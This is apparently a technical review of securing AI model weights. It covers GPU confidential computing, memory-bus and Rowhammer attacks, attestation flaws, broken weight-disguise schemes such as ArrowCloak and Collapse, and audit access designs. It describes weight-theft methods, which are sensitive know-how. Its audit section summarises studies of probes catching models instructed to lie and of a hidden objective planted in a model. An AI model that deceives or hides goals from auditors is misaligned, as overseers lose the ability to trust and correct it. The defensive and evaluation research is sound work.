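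Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. NVIDIA reports performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights on the newer B300. It advertises 98% of normal performance in the subtitle, but only two of the fourteen settings listed reached that, and the average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA sells the chips, so this isn't an independent check either. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites earlier measurements of about 10 to 20% extra latency. This second-hand figure may reflect older hardware or unpatched software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an academic study of overhead, at least supports the explanation, since it attributes most of the overhead on the H100 to encrypted transfers and slower task launches.

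Even a loss of 20% would be small next to the value of a frontier model. Model size could be a bigger problem. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory (183 gigabytes each), which is enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight, plus working space. Larger deployments use several machines, and confidential mode blocks the usual fast method of sending data directly between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows them down.

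NVIDIA has been extending the protection to larger systems. In August 2025 its software allowed only one B200 in each confidential virtual machine, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid could test eight. NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72 at the start of 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single rack.

### Are the weights encrypted in GPU memory?

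A GPU can protect its memory by isolating it, which means refusing the host's requests to read it. It can also encrypt the contents so that someone who taps the memory chips directly cannot read them. Published accounts disagree about which of these protections NVIDIA's GPUs use.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs encrypt model weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100, a Hopper chip, leaves HBM unprotected but that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that the weights are unencrypted in HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that only access controls protect them.

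For Hopper the answer is clear. NVIDIA does not encrypt the HBM, because it considers memory inside the package safe from common physical tools.

NVIDIA's documents on Blackwell support Jain and colleagues. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes encrypted NVLink as an addition in Blackwell but doesn't mention encrypted HBM. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with its memory chips outside the package, encrypts the traffic to those chips, but makes no such claim for the B200, which is described on the same page. An omission isn't proof, and one sentence in the white paper does refer to keys for "GPU memories". But a company that advertises encryption for a cheaper product would be unlikely to omit it for its main one. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, a developer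 should assume that weights on a B200 are isolated but not encrypted.

| GPU | Weights in GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Isolated, not encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Isolated, no clear claim of encryption | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Isolated, with encrypted traffic to external chips | One GPU per virtual machine in August 2025 |
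| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Isolated, encryption unclear | Encrypted |

The last row is uncertain because encrypting every connection does not necessarily encrypt the data held in memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises confidentiality for models across the whole rack but does not specify whether the memory contents are encrypted.

Leaving the HBM unencrypted makes no difference against an intruder who has only software, as long as the isolation works. It matters if someone can open the chip package and read the memory inside. Gu and colleagues describe this as technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip, and both they and NVIDIA leave it out of their threat models. Encrypting the HBM would make the attack harder still, but readable weights would still exist somewhere on the chip.

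Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights across memory so that a raw copy would be hard to reassemble. They say they want to make the attacker's work harder, and they don't claim that the method keeps the weights secret.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Confidential computing does fix one serious vulnerability. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier attack that reconstructed neural networks without loss by recording the unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU. In confidential mode, that traffic would be encrypted.

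The encryption of the CPU's own memory reveals when a value repeats at the same address. A server may have terabytes of memory, and to keep it fast, chip makers use encryption that always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a memory cell holds 5, then 6, then 5 again, an observer sees the same ciphertext the first and third times. When the values come from a small range, this can be enough to work out what they are without decrypting them.

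In HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, researchers exploited this weakness by watching how the ciphertexts changed while a neural network ran inside a CPU's protected memory. From those changes they produced weights that worked much like the originals. The attack is now mainly of historical interest because it needed software access to the ciphertexts, and AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding, which denies the host that access.

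Someone with physical access can still read the ciphertexts from the wires. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and can observe the signals passing through it. The earlier two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), they affected SGX, Intel's technology for protecting individual programs, on third-generation Xeon server processors.

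The October attack, TEE.fail, worked on current hardware. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech attacked machines with DDR5 memory, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. They built their interposer from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000. An account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, which a host that installed it already has.

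For model weights, the most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys. An attacker who has such a key can sign a statement that a machine is protected when it isn't. The researchers showed that this also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because the GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. They could run AI workloads with no TEE protection at all while the attestation appeared valid. A developer's server that received this attestation would send the key that decrypts the weights, and the host could then read everything.

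Chip makers have not released a general fix. According to a news report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post, Intel's early enclaves protected at most 256 megabytes, little enough to encrypt the same value differently each time, but doing this for terabytes would slow a server badly. According to the same report, the researchers suggested a stopgap of storing a changing counter next to each piece of data so that ciphertexts stop repeating. Programs would need a special memory layout to use it.

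### Attestation of the wrong machine

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web traffic. The researchers found that a client could check a legitimate server's genuine attestation and then unknowingly encrypt its data to a different, compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

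The flaw was rated high severity and affected two real products, Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast from Edgeless Systems. A developer's key server would run the same risk if it used the same protocol, and sending the key to the wrong machine once would be enough to lose the weights.

According to SC Media, the cause is the protocol's focus on whether the software is intact rather than where the server is. The group that writes the internet standard for attested TLS is now using formal verification, in which a computer checks the protocol's logic. This may improve the protocol, but the client would still have to trust the chip maker. SC Media adds that researchers and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, question whether confidential computing can give European countries real control over their data.

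### GPUBreach

The TEE attacks above went through the CPU or the connection. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked a GPU's memory directly, without physical access. It used Rowhammer, in which very rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. A program with only ordinary user rights could then read and change all of the GPU's memory. It extracted the weights of a language model that another process was using, and secret keys from one of NVIDIA's cryptographic libraries. The attack also gave control of the whole computer.

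They demonstrated this on the RTX A6000, an older GPU common in workstations and available from cloud companies, with error correction turned off. Error correction repairs some flipped bits, but it can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and uses 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with error correction off by default.

GPUBreach attacked the A6000, which comes from the generation before Hopper and has no full confidential mode, so it did not break confidential computing. The A6000 also uses GDDR6 memory, and Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM in server GPUs. But they note that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect. They reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update the notice.

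This matters for weights because a GPU isolates programs from one another using tables that record which program may use which part of the memory. On the A6000, those tables were in the same memory that the attacker could disturb. Whether a similar attack could work on an H100 or B200 in confidential mode is an open question.

### When the host is the adversary

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. Intel had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM. Schneier agrees that the attacks need physical access, but writes that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied under Schneier's post that TEEs are mainly useful against malicious software on the same machine, and that protecting a whole computer from physical attack would take anti-tamper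 mechanisms like those in specialised key-storage devices.

Stubbs is probably right about what the technology can do, and Schneier about how companies sell it. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but list protection against basic ones as a goal, and they give an interposer on the memory bus as their example of a basic attack. TEE.fail used such an interposer two months after that version of the paper came out. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory, but neither promises to protect it from interposers. A developer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could wrongly believe that someone protects against this attack.

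How much the exclusion matters depends on who hosts the model. If the developer runs it in its own data centre, a TEE can protect the weights from remote intruders and most of the developer's staff, and the developer can guard the building. At a large cloud company, the likely thief is an employee, who would have to attach a device to a particular server without colleagues noticing. The company can restrict and record who enters, and it has a reputation to protect. The chip makers' threat model fits both cases reasonably well.

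The chip makers' security claims exclude the attacks that a customer is best placed to carry out when it owns the building, as in the on-premises service that Amazon and Anthropic now offer. Such a customer can open the machine at any time, take months over an attack and start again if it fails. A foreign government may also have laboratories that can examine chips. Gu and colleagues count damage to the chip among the obstacles to reading HBM, but a government that had bought thousands of GPUs could afford to ruin some of them.

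Attestation can't rule out physical tampering, because an ordinary report covers only chips, firmware and software. It doesn't show which building the machine is in or whether someone has fitted an extra device between the processor and its memory. Revoking a certificate helps only after someone discovers that its key was stolen, and a government that had extracted a key would have good reason to keep that secret. To rely on a TEE in a customer's building, a developer would need some physical control over the hardware, such as its own guards and sealed enclosures with sensors that erase the keys if anyone opens the enclosure.

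## Disguised weights on an untrusted processor

Most machines don't have a GPU with a confidential mode. Phones, laptops and older servers often have a TEE on the CPU, but it is too slow to run a language model by itself. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) puts the slowdown at 112 times. Designers have therefore tried to split the work between a small TEE, which holds the secrets, and an ordinary GPU, which does the heavy multiplication. The machine's owner can read the GPU's memory, so the weights there are disguised. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach. But between 2025 and September 2026, researchers published three attacks that defeated most of the disguises that add little enough computation to be practical.

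### How the work is divided

The TEE decrypts the weights, disguises them and puts the disguised version in ordinary memory. For each layer, the GPU multiplies the disguised weights by the input and returns the result. The TEE removes the effect of the disguise, applies the nonlinear function and sends the GPU the next input. Most designs also disguise the activations sent to the GPU. SpliTEE, for example, adds noise that the TEE later subtracts.

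Wang, Dong and colleagues estimate in *Game of Arrows* (2025) that multiplying by weights makes up about 66% of a language model's operations and that the multiplications inside attention make up another 25%. If the GPU does both, the TEE is left with less than a tenth of the arithmetic, plus the work of removing the disguise.

These designs aim only to limit the device's owner to the black-box baseline described earlier. Researchers judge an attack by comparing the copy of the model it produces with a copy made from unprotected weights and a black-box copy made without the disguised weights.

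### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes each use one or more of the same four disguises. The toy layer can show how each disguise works. Its rows of weights are (2, −1) and (1, 3), so it should return 5 and 6 for the input (3, 1).

- A permutation changes the order of the rows.
- Scaling multiplies each row by its own secret number.
- A sparse mask adds secret numbers to a few of the weights.
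- A low-rank mask starts from one or a few secret rows and adds a different combination of them to each row of weights.

| Disguise | Disguised rows | GPU's result | TEE's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | (1, 3) and (2, −1) | 6 and 5 | Swap the two results |
| Scaling by 10 and 0.5 | (20, −10) and (0.5, 1.5) | 50 and 3 | Divide by 10 and 0.5 |
| Sparse mask, adding 4 to one weight | (2, 3) and (1, 3) | 9 and 6 | Subtract 4 × 1 from the first result |
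| Low-rank mask, adding (4, 1) once and twice | (6, 0) and (9, 5) | 18 and 32 | Subtract 13 and 2 × 13 |

For the low-rank mask, the TEE multiplies the secret row (4, 1) by the input once, gets 13, and uses that number to correct both results. This saves much more computation in a real model, as with the Llama-3-8B matrix earlier.

The masks that achieve this saving are weaker because they contain far fewer secret numbers than the perfect mask described earlier. Each one either repeats a pattern across the whole matrix or leaves most of the matrix unchanged. NNSplitter, which uses a sparse mask, changes only about 0.002% of the weights.

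### ArrowMatch

A row of weights is a vector, with a length and a direction. Scaling (2, −1) to (20, −10) makes the vector ten times as long without changing its direction. A permutation reorders the rows but also leaves their directions unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues reviewed eight earlier schemes and found that only GroupCover hid the directions. It does this by mixing groups of rows together, which requires much more computation in the TEE.

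Directions matter because companies usually build a model for phones or cars by fine-tuning a public model on private data, which changes the directions only slightly. The secret weights therefore roughly resemble the public ones, and a disguise that preserves directions preserves this resemblance.

Wang, Dong and colleagues built an attack called ArrowMatch on this weakness. They tested it against five schemes, on models that included BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT. They let the attacker collect labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the original training set. ArrowMatch's copies scored 1.67 times as high as black-box copies, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from unprotected weights, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

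The same paper proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which combines permutation and scaling with a low-rank mask built from a single secret row, so each arrow turns by a different amount. ArrowMatch gained only about 10% more against ArrowCloak than against a model kept entirely inside the TEE. On a machine with Intel's SGX, ArrowCloak reduced the total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running everything in the TEE.

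The experiment tested ArrowCloak against the attack it was designed to stop. Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that other attacks would fail too, because recovering the weights would require solving Learning with Errors (LWE).

### ArrowRevelio

That argument had the reduction backwards, as an earlier section explained, and in August 2026 Liu and colleagues described two more mistakes in it. The first is that scaling every matrix by the same large factor and rounding the results, to get the whole numbers that LWE uses, breaks the equation between the matrices. With a factor of 10, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 20 × 30 = 60, which is false.

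The second concerns randomness. LWE requires its public numbers and its errors to be independent, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the same secret weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues used the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors and checked that these changes followed a bell curve. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check, all 73 protected matrices in BERT passed, but only 1 of 48 in ViT and none of the 128 in either of two image generators did. Passing the check didn't protect BERT, which was the classifier Liu and colleagues copied most faithfully.

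In July, MOSAIC's designers had also noticed a flaw in the argument, but according to Liu and colleagues, they did not test whether anyone could recover the weights in practice. MOSAIC is a newer scheme described below.

ArrowCloak is also insecure in practice. All its masks within a matrix are multiples of the same secret row, as (4, 1) and (8, 2) are in the toy example. Across hundreds of rows, this common direction stands out from the weights. Liu and colleagues could estimate it to within 0.032 degrees in the matrices they measured.

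The ArrowRevelio attack used only the disguised weights and the public model that the secret one was fine-tuned from. It needed no queries or training data, and took about 11.5 seconds for BERT on a machine with one GPU. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the disguised weight vectors (the arrows) to their counterparts in the public model. The table gives the results for the four combinations that have a standard score.

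| Model and task | Original's score | Copy's score | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, recognising objects | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, judging sentiment | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two were image generators. In the published examples for one of them, the copy drew the same main subject as the original from the same prompt, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

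### Stronger masks and what they cost

An obvious improvement is to build the masks from more secret rows. The number of independent rows is the mask's rank. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT and calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need to remove each mask, as a share of what it would need to run the protected layers itself.

| Mask rank | Agreement between copy and original | Work to remove the mask |
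|---|---|---|
| 1 (original ArrowCloak) | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, positive and negative, so random guesses would agree with the original about half the time. At rank 512 the copy is therefore useless. The attack still correctly matched 99.98% of the weight vectors at that rank, but it failed because the mask had hidden too much of their contents. However, rank 512 also makes the TEE do as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the split has no purpose. At rank 256 the TEE does half as much arithmetic, and the copy still agrees with the original far more often than chance.

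These percentages are based on operation counts, not measured running times. They also come from one small model and one attack, so a different attack might do better at high ranks.

### Collapse

ArrowCloak might have been one unlucky design. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the problem was wider. They proved that any efficient combination of the four disguises, in any order and with any number of repetitions, can take the form

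$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ a low-rank mask, $D$ a scaling and $\Pi$ a permutation. A designer who adds another layer of the same disguises gets the same formula with different secret numbers. An attack on the formula therefore threatens every scheme of this kind.

None of the four disguises mixes the weight vectors with one another, and their masks are either sparse or confined to a few directions, so most of the information about the vectors' directions survives. Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse, an attack that exploits this weakness, on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights. The attacker had several differently disguised versions of the same weights, the public base model, and labelled data amounting to 1% of the training set. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

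| Protection | Disguises | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.11% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.59% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| ArrowCloak | Permutation, scaling and low-rank mask | 90.33% |
| Full formula | All four | 89.97% |
| Weights completely hidden | Black-box copy | 62.51% |

Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once, so the small differences between schemes mean little. They tested the published ways of disguising weights, not the complete systems. But with every disguise, the attacker's results were within about one percentage point of those with the unprotected weights.

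The same experiments suggest why designers had trusted these schemes. An attacker who used the disguised weights directly reached an average accuracy of about 40%, worse than one who ignored them and started from the public model. A designer who tested no more sophisticated attack would have concluded that the disguise worked. Xiong and colleagues, who designed LoRO, had reported a model-stealing accuracy of 0.94×, compared with at least 3.37× for earlier methods, and a running time only 1.49 times that of an unprotected model.

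Some schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, replace their secret numbers regularly to give an observer less time to study them. A perfect mask requires fresh random numbers each time. For structured masks, however, Zhou and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, changing the numbers more often can make the weights easier to recover. Every change gives the device's owner another version of the same weights, and because each version hides something different, comparing them reveals more than any one version does.

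### New disguises

Zhou and colleagues also proposed an extended scheme with two new disguises. One replaces each weight vector with a combination of two weight vectors. The other mixes the matrix along its rows as well as its columns. Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as that of black-box copies.

The average makes the scheme look slightly better than it is. In one test, the copy made with the disguised weights scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% for the black-box copy, so the disguised weights may still have helped the attacker. In other tests it scored well below the black-box copy, which lowers the average, but an attacker could always ignore the disguised weights and match the black-box result. If those tests count as ties, copies made with the disguised weights scored about 6% higher on average than black-box copies, rather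 than the same, though some of this may be chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to the new disguises, and they explicitly don't claim universal security. ArrowCloak was in a similar position in 2025, after its designers had tested it against ArrowMatch.

Speed is another problem. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds under the extended scheme and 923 under ArrowCloak. The GPU was busy for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of that time. Nearly all the rest was spent moving data, and disguising and correcting it inside the TEE. The prototype used Python, so careful engineering would probably make it faster, but the TEE and the GPU would still have to exchange data at every layer.

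*SLIP* (2024) instead splits each matrix into two parts. A secure machine keeps the more sensitive part, which needs little computation, and a cheaper, vulnerable machine holds the rest. The paper describes this as provably secure, with no loss of accuracy. A developer needs to know whether the proof rules out building a useful model from the exposed part, or only recovering the missing part exactly.

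*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) hides the weights of image classifiers among decoys. Copies reportedly did no better than random guessing, but the evidence again comes from experiments with attacks known at the time. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) divides existing schemes into those that have security guarantees but exchange data with the TEE too often, and those that are fast but insecure. It proposes a scheme intended to avoid both problems.

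### Amulet

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces these exchanges to two per request. The TEE disguises the whole model once, in advance. For each request, the TEE disguises the input and the GPU runs every layer, including the nonlinear functions, on disguised numbers. The TEE then turns the result into a readable answer. In tests on models ranging from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to GPT-2, this took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected model, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE.

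Amulet's security claim is much stronger than those of the schemes above. Mao and colleagues present an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model leaks no information about the original weights, which would hold however much computing power the attacker had. They also allow for an attacker who controls the operating system and the GPU and sends any number of inputs of any kind, whereas most of the other schemes assume an owner who follows the rules.

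Mao and colleagues acknowledge limits to the claim. It assumes that nobody can see inside the TEE, so it does not hold against the hardware attacks in the previous section. It also excludes black-box copying, though the TEE makes this harder by returning only the final answer, such as a label, without the scores behind it. Amulet does not try to keep the input private, since the device's owner supplies it.

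The phrase "does not leak information" also needs care. For the linear layers, Amulet multiplies the weight matrix by secret random matrices on both sides:

$$\widetilde W=P\,W\,Q$$

Amulet multiplies the weights by secret numbers, whereas the perfect mask described earlier added a random number to each weight. If the matrix were a single weight of 0, the product would be 0 whatever the secret numbers were, and anyone could tell. An added mask would hide a 0 as well as any other value. Real weight matrices are not all zeros, so this does not break Amulet, but a guarantee for multiplicative disguises has to specify which matrices it covers. A developer would also want it to cover both the stored weights and the disguised activations that the owner can collect over many requests.

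Amulet mixes whole matrices instead of reordering, rescaling or lightly masking their rows, so it doesn't fit the formula that Collapse attacks. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it.

### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released in July 2026, is meant for much larger models. zkSecurity, a security company, describes it in a one-line summary as running transformers with around 70 billion weights on untrusted processors, with security based on LWE and Learning Parity with Noise.

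Assumptions of this kind may allow a mask that requires little computation without being obvious. A mask derived from a short secret is easy to remove, but it has a pattern. Adding small random errors can hide the pattern from anyone who doesn't know the secret, provided that LWE is hard for the numbers used. The errors remain in the model's answers. The summary reports accuracy close to that of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but a reader commenting on the same post objects that one coding test is weak evidence of how errors build up over long answers.

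*Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing system, gives the best available figures on MOSAIC's speed. It reports a test of MOSAIC's own code on one trusted and three untrusted H200s, which are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The test needed three untrusted GPUs because the masked weights take up about 290 gigabytes. The untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds per token, and the trusted one took 43. At that speed, an answer of 200 English words would take a little over two minutes. This is slow for a chatbot but far faster than homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation for a model of similar size.

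Maverick generated text 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC in the same comparison. However, Maverick's times exclude the time spent preparing its masks, and the two systems offer different guarantees.

MOSAIC still needs trusted hardware, but it reduces the number of GPUs the developer has to trust from four to one. If that GPU is in the customer's building, the customer can still try to attack it physically. In this test the trusted part was a data-centre GPU, so the arrangement would not suit a phone. A company with four H200s could also run the whole model in confidential mode, probably with a much smaller loss of speed.

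### Scrambled memory

CloakLM, the memory-scrambling system mentioned in the previous section, disguises where the weights are stored but leaves their values unchanged. Programs that serve language models normally store each layer in one long block of GPU memory and read the blocks in a fixed order. Jain and colleagues point out that this regularity can be enough for a thief with only a raw copy of the memory to work out where each layer begins, what shape it has and which numbers belong to it.

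CloakLM scatters the blocks across memory and shuffles weights within and between layers. It also regulates traffic between the CPU and GPU to leave an intruder less spare capacity for copying data out. The serving program keeps a map of where everything is, and in tests with Llama and Qwen models it ran at close to its normal speed.

CloakLM is meant to stop outsiders who can obtain raw data but not the map, such as another customer of the same cloud company, someone who controls a neighbouring GPU, or someone who taps the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Its protection depends on the operating system, the drivers and the serving program being secure. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who takes those over, or can read the map, can defeat it. A customer who runs the model on its own machines normally controls the operating system, so CloakLM would add little protection against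 that customer unless the serving program ran inside a TEE that kept the map from them.

### Models without a public relative

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all worked on models fine-tuned from public ones. A developer who trains a frontier model from scratch and publishes nothing closely related to it gives attackers no public model to use as a reference. The largest model in the Collapse tests had 1.54 billion weights, about a fifth as many as Llama-3-8B.

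Liu and colleagues measured how much the reference matters by repeating their attack on GPT-2 with an independently trained public model of the same architecture. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the weight vectors correctly, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about what guessing would give on a task with two answers.

This failure shows that one attack needs the right public model, but the disguise may still not protect a model without one. ArrowRevelio and Collapse also exploit patterns in the masks that don't depend on how the developer trained the model. Larger models may not be safer either. Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that, under certain conditions, a mask's shared direction becomes easier to estimate as the matrices get wider, and frontier models probably have much wider matrices than BERT.

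The reference could also appear later. If the developer published an early version of the same model, or someone leaked one, an attacker who had kept the disguised weights could compare the two.

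## Access schemes proposed and tried for audits and research

Auditors are in some ways easier to accommodate than customers, because they need a model for only days or weeks, the developer can choose whom to admit, and the weights can usually stay in the developer's own data centre. But auditors want to see more of the model than customers do. Many also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, since a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions.

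### What auditors miss from outside

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with only black-box access, who can send prompts and read answers, will miss problems that other methods would find. An auditor with gradients can search systematically for inputs that make a model misbehave, and one who can fine-tune the model may bring out abilities it has learned but doesn't normally show. Activations give some evidence of how the model reached an answer. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, such as the developer's records of how it trained the model and the results of its internal tests. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope.

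Experiments give mixed support for the idea that auditors do better with more than API access. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights helped. Goyal and colleagues also cite work in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than black-box ones.

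The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Wording in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
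| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The match with the code's wording is their own interpretation. Black-box auditors may still see more than the public does, such as the model's reasoning or a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

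Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the audited company, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Where deeper access stops helping

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each step deeper into a model helps an auditor, compared with making more queries or using a larger auditing program. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks.

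The fairness task was to estimate the gap, which can range from 0 to 1, between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and the probes received 4 to 100 of each classifier's answers. For reasonably large probes, more answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while adding the logits and all the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate the averages accurately.

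In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The score is the chance that a probe rates a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes given only the classifier's prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries per model.

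The developer in this test returned genuine activations for the wrong input. A developer that also forged the activations would be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues point out that faking activations across many layers is more difficult than changing one answer.

The lie detection task used four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Some of the models' instructions told them to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, the probe scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored using 3,000 transcripts without the layer. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

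The probes achieved this using only each layer's average activations over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers per layer. A developer could perhaps return summaries like these and keep the raw activations private.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model chose a different answer from its usual one when the request seemed harmful. On these lies, the probes for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and adding hidden layers made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues think the extra detail may have led the probes to specialise in the lies they were trained on.

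These results are a reason to ask what an audit is for before demanding full access. But they come from three tasks and one style of probe. None of the tests involved fine-tuning the model or inspecting its weights, so the results don't address the argument that fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities. That argument matters most for audits of dangerous capabilities.

### Sending the auditor's code to the model

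Researchers already send their code to models on remote servers. They write experiments with NNsight, a programming library for examining and changing a model's activations, and run them on large models through a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric. Tlaie and Farrell cite both as evidence that the tools exist. But the service hosts models whose weights are public, so it shows that studying activations remotely is practical but does not establish that this would be safe for a model with secret weights.

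The protection here is ordinary access control. The researcher has no direct access to the machine, and its operator can read the researcher's code and prompts. If the model were secret, the operator would also have to check the results, because code that can read the weights could include them in its output. Tlaie and Farrell suggest restricting the types of query, keeping records that nobody can alter, and limiting bandwidth. A bandwidth limit makes it slow to copy out a file as large as a frontier model, but it does less to prevent leaks through activations and gradients.

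### Enclave pilots

When an evaluator tests a model through an interface on the developer's servers, the developer can still see the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. They propose running the test inside an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, so that neither side can see the other's secrets.

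OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this on a small scale in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side first provided a mock version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote test code using the mock versions, and both organisations read and approved it. The real model and questions were then sent, encrypted, to a virtual machine with an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The machine ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

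Nothing in this pilot was secret, since GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer might want to hide. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call, and only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the data and running the code.

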